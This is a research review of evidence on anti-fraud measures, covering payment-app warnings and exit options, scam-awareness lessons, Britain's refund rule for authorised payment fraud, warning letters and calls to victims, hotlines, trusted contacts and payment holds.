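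Akesson and colleagues don't report d′ or c, but both can be roughly calculated from their averages. The control group refused 78 per cent of frauds and 43 per cent of genuine payments, which gives a d′ of 0.95. With text warnings, the figures were 82 and 49 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.94. By this estimate, the text warnings made people more reluctant to pay at all but didn't help them recognise fraud. Exit options alone raised d′ only to about 1.1, so most of their effect was also to make people more cautious. Combining screening with exit options made people much more cautious (c fell from −0.30 in the control group to −0.88), but it also made them better at recognising fraud, with d′ rising to about 1.75.

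Part of that improvement came from the app rather than its users. The researchers had written the frauds, so their screening could flag each one correctly, and participants could get the right answer by trusting the warning. A real bank has to guess which payments are fraudulent, so the gain in discrimination is best read as what a bank could achieve with a nearly perfect detector.

To test the effect of false alarms, the researchers split the people who had screening into two groups. The app classified every payment correctly for the first group, but wrongly flagged some genuine payments as risky for the second. The false alarms made no difference to fraud, which was 14 per cent in both groups. Genuine payments were about 59 per cent in the first group and 56 per cent in the second.

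This drawback is small, but the experiment was a mild test of it. The result averages all four screening versions, including the two without exit options, where warnings had little effect anyway. Each participant had only two genuine payments to make, so nobody could see more than two false alarms. Customers who have seen thirty pointless warnings from their bank over a year may well respond differently to the next one, and a single-session experiment can't test that.

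The trade-off also looks better in the experiment than it would in a bank. Akesson and colleagues point out that the best version cut fraudulent payments by 81 per cent and genuine ones by only 12 per cent. But one in three payments in the experiment was fraudulent. If one in a thousand were, the same percentage-point changes would stop 18 frauds in every 100,000 payments and lose about 7,000 genuine payments. A real bank would do better than this if it showed the buttons only on suspicious payments. Some of the 7,000 customers would also save the payment for later and make it the next day, which the published results don't distinguish from a refusal.

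### Older participants

Participants aged 65 and over were 3 percentage points less likely than those aged 18 to 24 to make the fraudulent payment, after adjustment for sex and income. They were also 23 points less likely to make the genuine ones. In the control group, people over 55 paid 22 per cent of frauds and 46 per cent of genuine requests, while those under 35 paid 24 and 66 per cent. The older group was somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of payment apart (d′ of about 0.7, compared with 1.1 for the younger group), but fell for no more frauds because it refused so many payments overall.

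This may reflect the task as much as the participants. Akesson and colleagues suggest that older adults are less familiar with the technology and abandon a payment at the first sign of trouble. Removing needless warnings helped older adults most. Screening alone, which dropped the warning from payments it rated as safe, raised genuine payments among the over-55s from 46 to 61 per cent and had little effect on them among the under-35s. It didn't significantly change fraud in either group.

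The best version, with screening and exit options, cut fraudulent payments from 22 to about 2 per cent among the over-55s and from 24 to 5 per cent among the under-35s. The researchers conclude that exit options work better for older people, but the differences between age groups are about as large as chance would produce, so the safer conclusion is that the options worked at every age. Only a tenth of the participants were 65 or over, and all participants were comfortable enough online to take a web survey, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with dementia.

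### Warning fatigue

The fraud was each participant's first, second or third payment, so the researchers could see whether each element's effect wore off. Text warnings cut fraud by 8 percentage points when the fraud came first, by 4 when it came second, and not at all when it came third. With screening and exit options, fraudulent payments fell from 27 to 5 per cent when the fraud came first and from 18 to 1 per cent when it came third.

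The effect of text warnings apparently fell from 8 points to none within about 20 minutes. The evidence for this decline is weaker than it looks, because the drop is slightly less than twice its standard error. Participants without the extra warnings also grew warier over time, which left less room for the warnings to help. Exit options kept working despite this. One possible reason is that customers have to read a warning each time for it to work, while a row of buttons makes them choose between paying and not paying even if they read nothing.

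Researchers call this loss of effect warning fatigue. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, argues for fewer warnings, aimed at high-risk payments, because customers who see a warning on every payment learn to tap through it. Such warnings also put some people off safe payments. The evidence for fatigue comes mostly from other kinds of choice, and the review says only that it "could also be present" in payments. The experiment supports targeting, since screening raised genuine payments by 8 points without a significant rise in fraud.

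Warning fatigue is probably especially bad in romance scams. UK Finance (2026) reports that victims make 9.7 payments on average before realising they are being defrauded, so a bank that warns about each payment may show the same message nine or ten times. After the first payment, the scammer writes back with thanks and affection, which seems to the victim like proof that the warning was wrong. Rewording the warning would not prevent this.

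### From the simulation to a real payment

None of the three tasks was a romance scam. Akesson and colleagues chose scams that cause large losses and that they could re-create online in a reasonable time, which ruled out months of courtship. Their participants had no emotional attachment to the kitchen fitter or the laptop seller. A "Cancel" button helps somebody who half suspects a seller, but a person trying to rescue a fiancé from a foreign hospital wants to pay and already knows they could refuse. The scammer can also coach the victim to ignore the screen, as scammers do with bank tellers and warnings in shops.

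The instructions told participants that some of the payments might not be legitimate. The researchers believe this made people suspicious and so exaggerated the loss of genuine payments. It probably exaggerated the benefits too, since suspicious people are more likely to press an exit button. The control group refused 43 per cent of genuine payments, a rate no bank could sustain. Outside the experiment, people usually pay bills without thinking about fraud, so a warning has to make them suspicious in the first place.

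There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice. Participants had only about a pound at stake, and nobody was on the phone urging them to hurry. Of the 15,888 people recruited, 44 per cent didn't complete all three tasks, and those who did were probably more patient than the average bank customer. The eight groups ended up almost equal in size, so no version seems to have driven away more people than the others. About a quarter of participants complained of unnecessary steps in the control app, and the exit options in the best versions didn't raise that figure.

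A test on live payments would settle much of this. Akesson and colleagues explain that it might need many millions of payments, because fraud is rare, and that the bank would need to know afterwards which payments had been fraudulent. Axiom Economics notes that there is less research on whether such measures work in real settings. The experiment gives good evidence about which designs to try first, but not that a bank using them would see fraud fall by 81 per cent.

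The exit options also combined three actions, so the results don't show whether people cancelled, waited or wanted to speak to someone. Customers who select "save for later" choose to pause, whereas delays imposed by the bank raise different questions and have separate evidence.

### Teaching people the signs of a scam

If on-screen warnings mostly make people more cautious, lessons given in advance might improve their judgement. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) tested this with 106 young adults, mostly students of about 20, and 108 older adults with an average age of 70. Everyone judged 24 emails, half of them scams. One group then read a list of common signs of a scam: an incorrect sender address, spelling mistakes, urgency, a link to click, and a request for sensitive information. Another group read the same list, typed it out, and practised by clicking on the signs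 in three scam emails. A control group only looked at the three emails. Everyone then judged 24 new emails.

After the lesson, the people who had practised caught 81 per cent of scams, up from 70 per cent, but recognised 46 per cent of genuine emails, down from 59 per cent. Neither group that received the lesson got better at telling scams from genuine emails, at either age. Both became clearly more inclined to answer "scam". Reading the list had much the same effect as practising with it.

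The lesson also made people more confident. Average confidence rose from 7.3 to 7.7 out of 10 among those who had practised, and from 6.8 to 7.3 among those who had only read the list. The control group's confidence didn't change. People who become more confident in their judgement without getting better at it may be less likely to ask someone else, although the experiment didn't test that.

Alberts and colleagues see the caution as useful because it may reduce vulnerability to scams. That is reasonable for emails. Ignoring a real message from a bank usually does little harm, since the bank will write again, while falling for a false one can cost thousands. Mistaken suspicion is more harmful when it falls on something more valuable, such as a relationship. Wrongly persuading someone that their partner is a criminal does damage that a second message can't repair.

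Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with different materials in *Financial fraud in developing countries*, an online experiment in Kenya, where mobile money is widespread. They tested common tips for detecting scams, using real scams and real official messages from the country. The tips didn't help people tell the scams from the genuine messages, and they made people over-cautious. Kubilay and colleagues think this is partly because official messages often contain features that the tips describe as signs of a scam.

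The same explanation probably fits the American emails. Real banks also send links, ask for urgent action and request personal details. If genuine and fraudulent messages share most of the signs on a list, learning the list will raise suspicion of both. A tip can improve judgement only if it names something that scammers do and honest senders don't. "Beware of urgency" fails that test because banks send urgent messages too, but "Never move money to a 'safe account'" would pass if no bank ever made that request.

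Survey evidence is more favourable to education. In *Caught in the Net*, Us-Salam, Jose and Kelly (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 Irish adults and found that people who knew more about fraud were less likely to have experienced it, while people with more general financial knowledge were not. This may be because naturally wary people both learn about fraud and avoid it. The strongest behavioural predictor was risky online conduct, but that measure included sending money to unknown individuals, which can be part of the fraud itself rather than a cause of it.

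A trial in Ireland could have settled some of this. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) is a registered plan by a team from the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin to show 3,000 people a simulated banking app with general tips, tips tailored to the particular scam, a visual warning, or neither tips nor a warning. The team planned to measure overconfidence and count genuine and fraudulent payments separately, so the trial would have shown whether people got better at recognising fraud or just became more reluctant to pay. It was due to end in May 2025, but the registry contains no results and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

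### Britain's refund rule

The British rule on refunds for authorised payment fraud took effect in October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) set it for Faster Payments, which carries near-instant bank transfers, and the Bank of England set a similar one for large same-day payments. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The bank that received the money bears half the cost. Members of the earlier voluntary code refunded 68 per cent of losses in 2023, while most firms outside it refunded very little.

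The rule gives warnings a legal role by setting a "consumer standard of caution", under which customers should pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly and answer the bank's questions. A bank may refuse to refund someone who fell short of this standard, unless a vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. A warning may therefore excuse the bank from refunding a payment as well as stop the customer from making it, but the same design doesn't always serve both purposes. A message written to win a later dispute might list every conceivable risk, which would make customers more likely to skip it.

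Some people feared that refunds would make customers careless. PSR (2026) figures for the first 18 months, in which firms refunded £316 million, give no indication that people became significantly less cautious. They may simply not know about the rule. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, cites a survey in which only 24 per cent of consumers were aware of it. ("APP", for authorised push payment, is the British term for payments of this kind.)

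Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023, before banks began preparing for it. The value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower, equivalent to £73 million a year, and their number fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month. Banks' extra costs for prevention and administration were £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But if the rule pushed scammers towards international payments, which it doesn't cover, and if late-reported scams fell as much as the others, the estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

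UK Finance objects that, by its own figures, authorised payment fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025. Most of the disagreement arises because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim sent the money. A claim closed in 2025 may concern an investment scam from 2023, so the payment date is a better guide to the rule's effect. But to make its comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Many romance and investment scams take longer to come to light, so nobody yet knows whether the rule reduced them.

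The rule took effect for every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies instead on the finding that the fall was largest at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand. Those firms had the most room to improve, and some told interviewers that the prospect of paying refunds drove their investment. But firms with an unusually bad year tend to have a better one afterwards whatever they do, which weakens this evidence. Fraud might have grown without the rule, though, in which case the true benefit is larger than 21 per cent.

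It is even harder to tell how much of the fall is due to warnings. Frontier Economics asked 23 firms what they had changed since April 2023. Most often, firms said they had improved in-house monitoring and made more use of outside tools for profiling customers and accounts. Many introduced more targeted warnings, but they also set up specialist teams to talk to customers, tightened payment limits and looked harder for "mule" accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. Closing a mule account prevents fraud without changing any customer's mind. One firm lost about half as much as it had forecast after adding machine-learning models, payment holds, checks on incoming money, clearer messages about the payee's name, warning screens and customer education, but its figures can't be used to separate the effects of these six measures.

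Warnings may therefore account for much of the £73 million fall or almost none of it. Even if they accounted for all of it, the 21 per cent fall would be close to the 18 per cent that text warnings achieved in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, and far below the 81 per cent achieved by the best version they tested. The comparison is loose, because British apps already carried warnings in 2023 and few firms are likely to have copied the exit options exactly.

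The rule also doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, two obvious ways for a romance-scam victim to send money to a supposed fiancé in another country or to an investment he recommends. A bank that owes no refund has less financial reason to interrupt such a payment with a warning or other measure.

As with teller training, a randomised comparison would show how much warnings help. About 35,000 scam payments a month still pass through Faster Payments, enough for a few large banks to run a comparison by showing customers different screens. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026, which would be a good time to ask for such a test.

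## Does it help to contact victims or give them a hotline?

Bank staff and payment screens can interrupt a fraud only in the few minutes when the customer is trying to pay. Police forces and consumer agencies have more time. They can search records of past payments for people who are probably being defrauded, then write to or phone them. They can also publish a number for victims to call. Researchers have tested letters and phone calls in randomised trials with past victims, but the figures for America's national elder-fraud hotline are mostly counts of calls.

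### Project Sunbird

Police and the Department of Commerce in Western Australia started Project Sunbird in 2012, using an approach that police in Queensland had pioneered. Police searched financial records for residents who were sending money to Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Togo or Sierra Leone, and picked out those who looked like fraud victims. WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*, published by the state's consumer-protection service, explains that officials first sent the household a letter warning of a possible scam. If the payments continued, they sent a second letter urging the person sending the money to stop. Both letters invited the recipient to call for advice.

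Officials sent 1,969 first letters between March 2013 and July 2014. The Conversation reports that 66 per cent of recipients stopped sending money and another 14 per cent sent less, based on their transfers in the three months before and after the letter. Of the people who kept sending money and got a second letter, 44 per cent stopped and 33 per cent sent less. WA ScamNet later published its own figures and kept monitoring people who had stopped.

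| Letters sent | When checked | Stopped after first letter | Stopped after second letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 to July 2014 | After three months | 66% | 44% |
| 2013–14 | Later check | 64% | 42% |
| 2014–15 | After three months | 78% | 62% |
| 2014–15 | Later check | 72% | 50% |

The later checks give lower figures because some people started sending money again. In 2014–15, about one in five of those who had stopped after a second letter resumed. The true share is probably higher, because WA ScamNet followed transfers only to October 2015. People who got a letter that July were followed for three months, compared with over a year for those who got one the previous August.

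Sunbird had no control group, so these percentages don't measure its effect. Victims also stop paying because they run out of money, grow suspicious on their own or lose touch with the scammer. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023), an American trial, followed 766 households that had sent money to mail scammers and received no warning. Over four months, postal inspectors detected no further payments from 71 per cent of them. The comparison is loose, because those households had fallen for postal lotteries and psychics, and some may have last paid more than a year earlier. But it shows that a 72 per cent stopping rate is possible even if the letters had no effect.

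"Stopped" also means only that the person stopped sending money to the five countries. Cross (2016) supports Sunbird in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, but warns that offenders were already asking for money by other routes. Some asked victims to send it to countries in Asia. Others used the Australian bank accounts of money mules, which reassured victims who knew that sending money overseas was risky. Police also told her of victims who had bought prepaid debit cards and forwarded them. A victim who shows the letter to the supposed fiancé may prompt him to suggest one of these routes.

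Some people who received warning letters were not scam victims. In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) began a similar project in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. It reports that about 60 per cent of almost 1,500 recipients stopped sending money for at least six weeks. Almost three quarters of those who contacted the agency were scam victims, who had lost A$1.7 million in total, or an average of A$34,000 each. These figures imply that about 50 victims and fewer than 70 people overall made contact, so more than nine in ten recipients seem never to have done so. Some of them may have been supporting relatives in Nigeria or Ghana, and if the letter frightened them into stopping, the ACCC would have counted them as successes.

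Reported losses to relationship scams in Western Australia fell by 55 per cent in 2015, from A$10.9 million to A$4.9 million, and WA ScamNet partly credits Sunbird. But reports of buying-and-selling scams, which Sunbird did not target, also halved, so people may have been reporting less. Cross also notes that a few victims with very large losses can greatly change the annual total.

The letters may still have done a lot of good. Two recipients told police they had been on the verge of suicide before the letter came. Three quarters of the victims the ACCC identified had started an online relationship, so these projects reached people in the middle of romance scams. The American trials were much better designed, but they covered scams that involve far less attachment.

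### Letters to people who had already paid

The US Postal Inspection Service investigates crimes committed through the mail. When inspectors find an address that scammers use to collect payments, they hold the envelopes sent there, usually for three months. The inspectors then return the envelopes to the victims with a yellow "return to sender" sticker and no explanation. A victim could easily conclude that the address was wrong.

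*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation would help. The researchers took return addresses from envelopes that inspectors intercepted between July 2021 and January 2023. The 16,903 usable entries came from only 2,857 addresses, about 70 per cent of which were also in customer databases that inspectors seized from scammers operating between 1999 and 2018.

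The researchers randomly assigned the addresses to three groups. The first, a control group, got nothing. The second got one letter, which told recipients that they had paid a scammer and might be targeted again, and explained how to recognise mail scams. The third got the same letter with a brochure inviting them to "Be a Fraud Fighter", followed by four more mailings at two-week intervals, including a brochure about who the scammers are and a card thanking recipients for fighting fraud. The researchers then removed undeliverable addresses, which left 2,253. Over the next four months, the inspectors recorded who answered another scam.

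| Group | Households | Answered another scam |
|---|---|---|
| No mailing | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
| Five mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

The five mailings cut repeat victimisation by 5 percentage points (p = 0.029). The published counts imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from just under 1 point to nearly 10, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. The single letter's effect of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. In relative terms, the five mailings reduced repeat victimisation by 18 per cent. Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, give 22 per cent, probably because they divided the difference by the lower rate instead of the control group's.

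This is some of the best evidence on any fraud warning, because the researchers counted actual payments by victims. The inspectors will have missed some payments, but they had no reason to miss more in one group than in another. The main doubt is how long the effect lasts. Monitoring ran for four months from late March, but the mailings continued into May, so for much of that time households had received a reminder within the past few weeks.

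The mailings seem to have worked better on occasional victims than on persistent ones. Among households with a long history of paying, the share that answered exactly one more scam was 17.7 per cent in the control group and 11.7 per cent among those sent five mailings. The share that answered three or more barely differed, at 9.1 and 8.7 per cent. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact* that a small percentage of victims in the seized databases accounted for most of the losses. The mailings may therefore have saved less than 18 per cent of the money.

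The sums in each envelope were also small, mostly between $20 and $40 in the databases. Five mailings to 1,000 households would mean about 50 fewer repeat victims over four months, and many of them would have sent only one cheque. The campaign is worth much more if it stops people early in a long series of payments. Victims in the databases took 201 days on average to make a second payment, but by the twenty-first they were paying every 20 days. An agency that learns of a first payment therefore has several months to act before the second.

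Langton and DeLiema credit the campaign's tone as well as its information. They advise social workers to be firm about the danger without blaming the victim, to explain how persuasive scammers are, and to tell victims that they can help others. This advice is sensible, but the trial can't confirm it because the group that got the "Fraud Fighter" material also got five times as much post. Five plain letters might have worked equally well.

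Few recipients seem to have resented being contacted. In a follow-up survey, about 85 per cent of those who answered the question wanted to be told if it happened again. About 10 per cent felt embarrassed, and 3 to 5 per cent were angry with the inspectors. But only 23 per cent of the people surveyed replied, and those who were offended may have been less likely to do so. Many respondents had also forgotten the letter. Langton and colleagues write that about 60 per cent recalled it, but in their table about 60 per cent did not.

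Targeting past victims probably matters. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a general warning about callers posing as the police, the tax authorities and others. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared fraud among older and younger customers before and after the message and found no significant effect. The study had only 247 fraud cases, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But most people who get a mass message aren't about to be defrauded and have little reason to remember it. The Justice Department's *Annual Report to Congress on Department of Justice Activities* (2025) counts nearly 15 million Americans reached by its awareness and training events in a year, but that figure doesn't measure whether any of them lost less money.

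### Warnings by telephone

Unlike a letter, a phone call lets people ask questions. Scheibe and colleagues tested warning calls in a 2014 field experiment, described in the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. Older volunteers from an AARP call centre phoned 895 people whom the Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. The volunteers warned some people about the type of scam that the researchers planned to imitate and others about a different type. They talked with the control group about television.

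Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer phoned the same people with a mock scam. The assistant told them that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. The caller asked them only to accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number at once. The researchers sorted the answers into outright acceptance, sceptical acceptance, hesitant refusal and outright refusal.

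Both warnings made outright acceptance less common. People who had heard about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while people who had heard about a different one were more likely to accept with doubts. The experiment ended before people would have paid the invoice or thrown it away, so it is hard to say how much money those doubts would save.

The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked after four. Perhaps people remembered the same-scam warning as a fact about one sales pitch and soon forgot it, while the other warning made them more suspicious in general. But if the groups were of equal size, each combination of warning and delay had only about 150 people, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. An agency that phones victims once shouldn't count on the call protecting them for more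 than a few weeks.

Reminders may help. Jensen and colleagues describe an online study by Burke and colleagues (2022) in which a short lesson on investment fraud still had an effect after six months if people got a reminder at three months. The caller's instructions may matter too. The FTC's review of scam-prevention messages describes a 2003 AARP study in which people who made their own plan for ending a sales call were less responsive to a later mock scam. Telling people to picture a man in a black ski mask whenever the phone rang did not protect them.

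People may remember a warning but not think of it when they need it. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7 per cent of scam victims already knew the scammers' method, but 67.4 per cent did not consider that they might be facing a scam. Knowing the method may still help, since an even larger share of people who escaped may have known it.

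Their own experiment supports the idea more directly. The researchers falsely told some of the 162 participants that con artists use white text on a black background to make people gullible, then showed everyone a bottled-water advertisement in that style. Among participants who read it carefully, those who had been warned were more suspicious, rating the advertiser's manipulative intent at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.2 without a warning. Among those doing sums while they read, the warning made almost no difference (4.5 and 4.4). Reading a bottled-water advertisement is very different from hearing that a fiancé is in hospital, but a scammer who keeps a victim frightened and busy probably also makes warnings less effective.

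### Do people in a scam call a hotline?

With a hotline, the victim has to call first. Some hotlines mainly help people after a fraud, while others are also meant to catch it in progress. The US National Elder Fraud Hotline helps older victims report crimes and find services, and AARP's helpline advises victims and their families. Britain's 159 connects callers to their own bank, and people in Singapore can call 1799 when they are unsure whether something is a scam.

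The National Elder Fraud Hotline received more than 50,000 calls in one year, according to the Justice Department. The Office for Victims of Crime, which runs it, says staff helped callers submit 4,125 complaint forms, apparently in the same year. That is about one form for every 12 calls, but the other calls weren't necessarily failures, because some people call several times and others only want advice. Neither figure measures how many callers were still sending money or how many stopped after the call.

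A hotline could help everyone who calls and still prevent little fraud, because the people in most danger may never call. Victims who believe in the relationship have no reason to ask for advice about fraud. People's confidence in their own judgement adds to the problem. The FTC's review cites a survey of 2,000 adults in which 83 per cent thought other people were more likely than themselves to be scammed.

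A Dutch survey suggests that people rarely ask for help when they encounter fraud. In *In their own words*, Junger, Koning and colleagues (2023) questioned 2,864 people and found 958 "near victims", who had met an attempted fraud but not fallen for it. Of these, 2.2 per cent (about 21 people) had contacted their bank or card company and 0.2 per cent had contacted the police, while 2.9 per cent had contacted the fraudster. Most near victims didn't need help, though, as 69 per cent recognised the fraud from what they already knew. Actual victims who thought the fraud could have been prevented most often said they should have looked for more information.

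Junger and colleagues also found that people who used any strategy other than their own knowledge of fraud were more likely to have become victims. But people who recognise a fraud at once have no reason to call anyone, so those who look for help are mostly people who were already in doubt. The finding therefore doesn't show that calling a bank is dangerous.

The outreach projects support the same conclusion. Few of the people who got the ACCC's letter seem to have contacted the agency, although many were probably losing money. The postal trial's survey included a question about whether people had talked to anyone about the scam. Among those who answered, 75 per cent of people who got the single letter and 64 per cent of those who got five mailings had talked to nobody. Shame may be part of the reason.

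A hotline may therefore do more good when somebody else starts the call. In the Columbus case, the branch manager called the fraud department and put her customer through, instead of just giving the customer a number. A bank could test this by randomly giving some suspected victims a number and connecting others directly to an adviser, then comparing how much each group lost over the following months. The same design could test the crisis-line messages that chatbots show to distressed users.

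### Scammers who offer to help

Fraud victims have good reason to be suspicious when an official phones unexpectedly, knows about their loss and offers to help, because scammers make the same call. After a romance scam, some scammers offer to recover the lost money for a fee. In these recovery scams, the caller may know how much the victim lost and what story they believed, and the victim may assume only a real investigator could know this. A fee of a few hundred dollars can also seem reasonable to someone hoping to recover $30,000.

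Scammers keep and sell the records that make this possible. In the American study, the scammers had logged how often each household paid, and how much, in the kind of customer-management software that ordinary businesses use. About 19 per cent of victims appeared in the records of more than one of the four enterprises. The 1 per cent who appeared in all four had paid 85 times on average.

In an experiment described in Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?*, researchers posing as an invented government agency contacted 644 people, aged 85.6 on average, about a possible leak of their personal details. Of these, 68.5 per cent ignored the contact, 15.1 per cent engaged but had doubts, and 16.4 per cent went along with it without any scepticism. Ignoring it was the right decision, but a real agency that made the same approach might also have failed to reach two thirds of the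 people it wanted to help.

Public warnings can make this worse. An anti-fraud expert at Spar Nord, quoted by Jensen and colleagues, found it odd for banks or the police to tell people not to trust callers who claim to be from a bank or the police. Following that advice means also distrusting the bank's fraud team when it phones. In the postal trial, concern that the letter was fake made up 4 per cent of the reactions recorded after the single letter and 7 per cent after five mailings.

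Agencies can reduce the problem by never asking for money or account details in a first contact, and by telling people to look up the agency's number themselves. A short public number such as 159 helps because a customer can hang up on a suspicious caller, dial it, and know who will answer. The Postal Inspection Service could offer even better proof that it is genuine by enclosing an explanation when it returns a victim's own envelope with the payment still inside. This would take extra work because machines currently send the envelopes back in batches, but a scammer would find it very hard to imitate.

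## Do trusted contacts and payment holds protect people?

Letters, hotlines and payment screens work only if the victim has second thoughts, but trusted contacts and payment holds depend less on that. A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance, whom the institution may alert if it sees signs of danger. In a payment hold, the institution temporarily refuses to release money while it looks into suspected exploitation. American regulators introduced the two together. The hold keeps the money in the account for a few weeks, and the contact can use that time to talk to the customer.

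### What a trusted contact may do

Since February 2018, American brokers have had to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for every retail account. FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, set this requirement in Rule 4512 and announced it in *Regulatory Notice 17-11*. Customers of any age can name a contact or decline to.

A trusted contact has far less power than an agent under a power of attorney, who can usually pay bills, move money and sell investments for the customer. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), a trusted contact can't make decisions about the account or carry out transactions. A broker may ask the contact how to reach a customer who has stopped answering, or about the customer's health if their mental capacity seems to be declining, and may tell the contact that it suspects exploitation.

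Privacy laws used to make it harder for staff to talk to a customer's trusted contact. Carlin and colleagues quote wording that a credit-union association now suggests, which lets staff tell the contact that the customer may be the target of a scam and that the contact might want to speak to the customer. The contact has no control over the money and can only try to persuade the customer.

A broker that puts a payment on hold must normally tell the trusted contact. It may skip a contact who is unavailable or who it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. The state laws that give investment advisers similar powers never require them to call the contact.

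In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42 per cent of investors said they had a trusted contact, up from 38 per cent in 2021, and 53 per cent said they didn't. Of those without one, 81 per cent couldn't recall a firm asking them to name one, and 49 per cent were willing to do so. If everyone who was willing named a contact, about two thirds of investors would have one. The survey doesn't cover people who have only a bank account.

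The Akron Legal News reports that some customers refuse to name a trusted contact because they think it means letting that person make decisions about their money. FINRA wants to let brokers use the more familiar term "emergency contact". NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, asks for a clear written explanation of when a firm may call the contact, which some firms have failed to provide. NASAA's proposal seems more useful, since customers can't sensibly choose a contact without knowing when the firm may call.

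### Who may hold a payment, and for how long

In January 2016, NASAA's members approved a model act, a template for state legislation. As National Law Review explains, it requires brokers and investment advisers to report suspected exploitation of older clients, and gives those who help immunity from liability. It also lets brokers and advisers delay a payment out of a client's account if they reasonably believe the payment will result in exploitation. The firm must then investigate and send its findings to the state securities regulator and to adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults.

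FINRA's Rule 2165 has given brokers a similar power nationwide since 2018. To use it, a broker must reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. The rule originally covered only money or securities leaving the account. The text in FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) also covers securities transactions, so a broker can stop a customer from selling shares to raise cash for a scammer.

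Only supervisory, compliance or legal staff may impose a hold under Rule 2165. Within two business days, the broker must notify everyone authorised to use the account, as well as the trusted contact, unless it suspects them of the exploitation or can't reach them. It must also start an internal review immediately and let legitimate payments, such as regular bills, go through. The hold can last up to 15 business days, and the broker can add another 10 if its review supports its suspicion. If it has also reported the case to a state authority or a court, it can add 30 more, for a total of 55 business days, or 11 weeks.

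Banks need separate legislation because neither the FINRA rule nor most versions of the model act cover ordinary bank accounts. About half of American states now have a "hold law" for banks. British banks must normally complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed them to take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it.

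| Power | Who may use it | Customers covered | Maximum hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model act | Brokers and investment advisers | Aged 65 and over, or protected by state law on vulnerable adults | 15 business days, or 25 if officials ask |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokers | Aged 65 and over, or adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect themselves | 55 business days, or longer if officials ask |
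| State bank laws | Banks | Usually aged 60 or 65 and over, or vulnerable | Varies by state |
| British regulations | Banks and other payment firms | Any age | Four business days from the customer's order |

The American limits can be too short for an investigation. In FINRA's 2020 survey of brokers, 53 per cent said they had been unable to resolve some cases within 25 business days, and investigations by adult protective services can take more than a year. FINRA (2026) has therefore asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to raise the maximum from 55 to 145 business days, or nearly seven months. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reports an industry group's objection that innocent investors might face "months-long freezes". A longer limit would give officials more time to confirm fraud, but it could also keep an investor's money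 frozen for longer when the suspicion is wrong.

FINRA has also proposed a "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for customers of any age. This would help a 45-year-old romance-scam victim, whom Rule 2165 doesn't cover unless they have an impairment. The broker would use the delay to talk to the customer away from the scammer and explain the type of fraud it suspects. The British power has much the same purpose, and British banks also have a financial reason to use it because they must refund many of the payments they fail to stop.

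### Immunity and the bankers' survey

A bank that refuses a customer's genuine instruction may be sued. Laurel Sykes, the chief risk officer of a Californian bank, describes this risk in the ABA Foundation's *State 'Hold' Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*, a report on a survey of American banks. California had no hold law for banks, so freezing an account over suspected fraud could make her bank liable for wrongly refusing cheques written on it. In 2024, the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have changed this.

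Hold laws usually give immunity to institutions that act in good faith. To delay a payment, a bank with immunity needs only honest grounds for suspicion, not proof that the customer's fiancé is fake. The model act includes such immunity. FINRA's rules offer a narrower "safe harbour", which means a broker that places a hold doesn't breach certain other FINRA rules, but the customer can still sue.

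None of this requires an American institution to hold a payment just because it suspects exploitation, though some state bank laws require a hold when officials order one. Rininger (2023) argues that merely permitting holds can still matter, because some institutions won't adopt a policy until the law expressly allows it. The survey gives this some support. Of 84 banks in states with hold laws, half had used those laws. About 59 per cent of banks in those states thought the law protected them well enough from liability, and the rest were unsure or disagreed.

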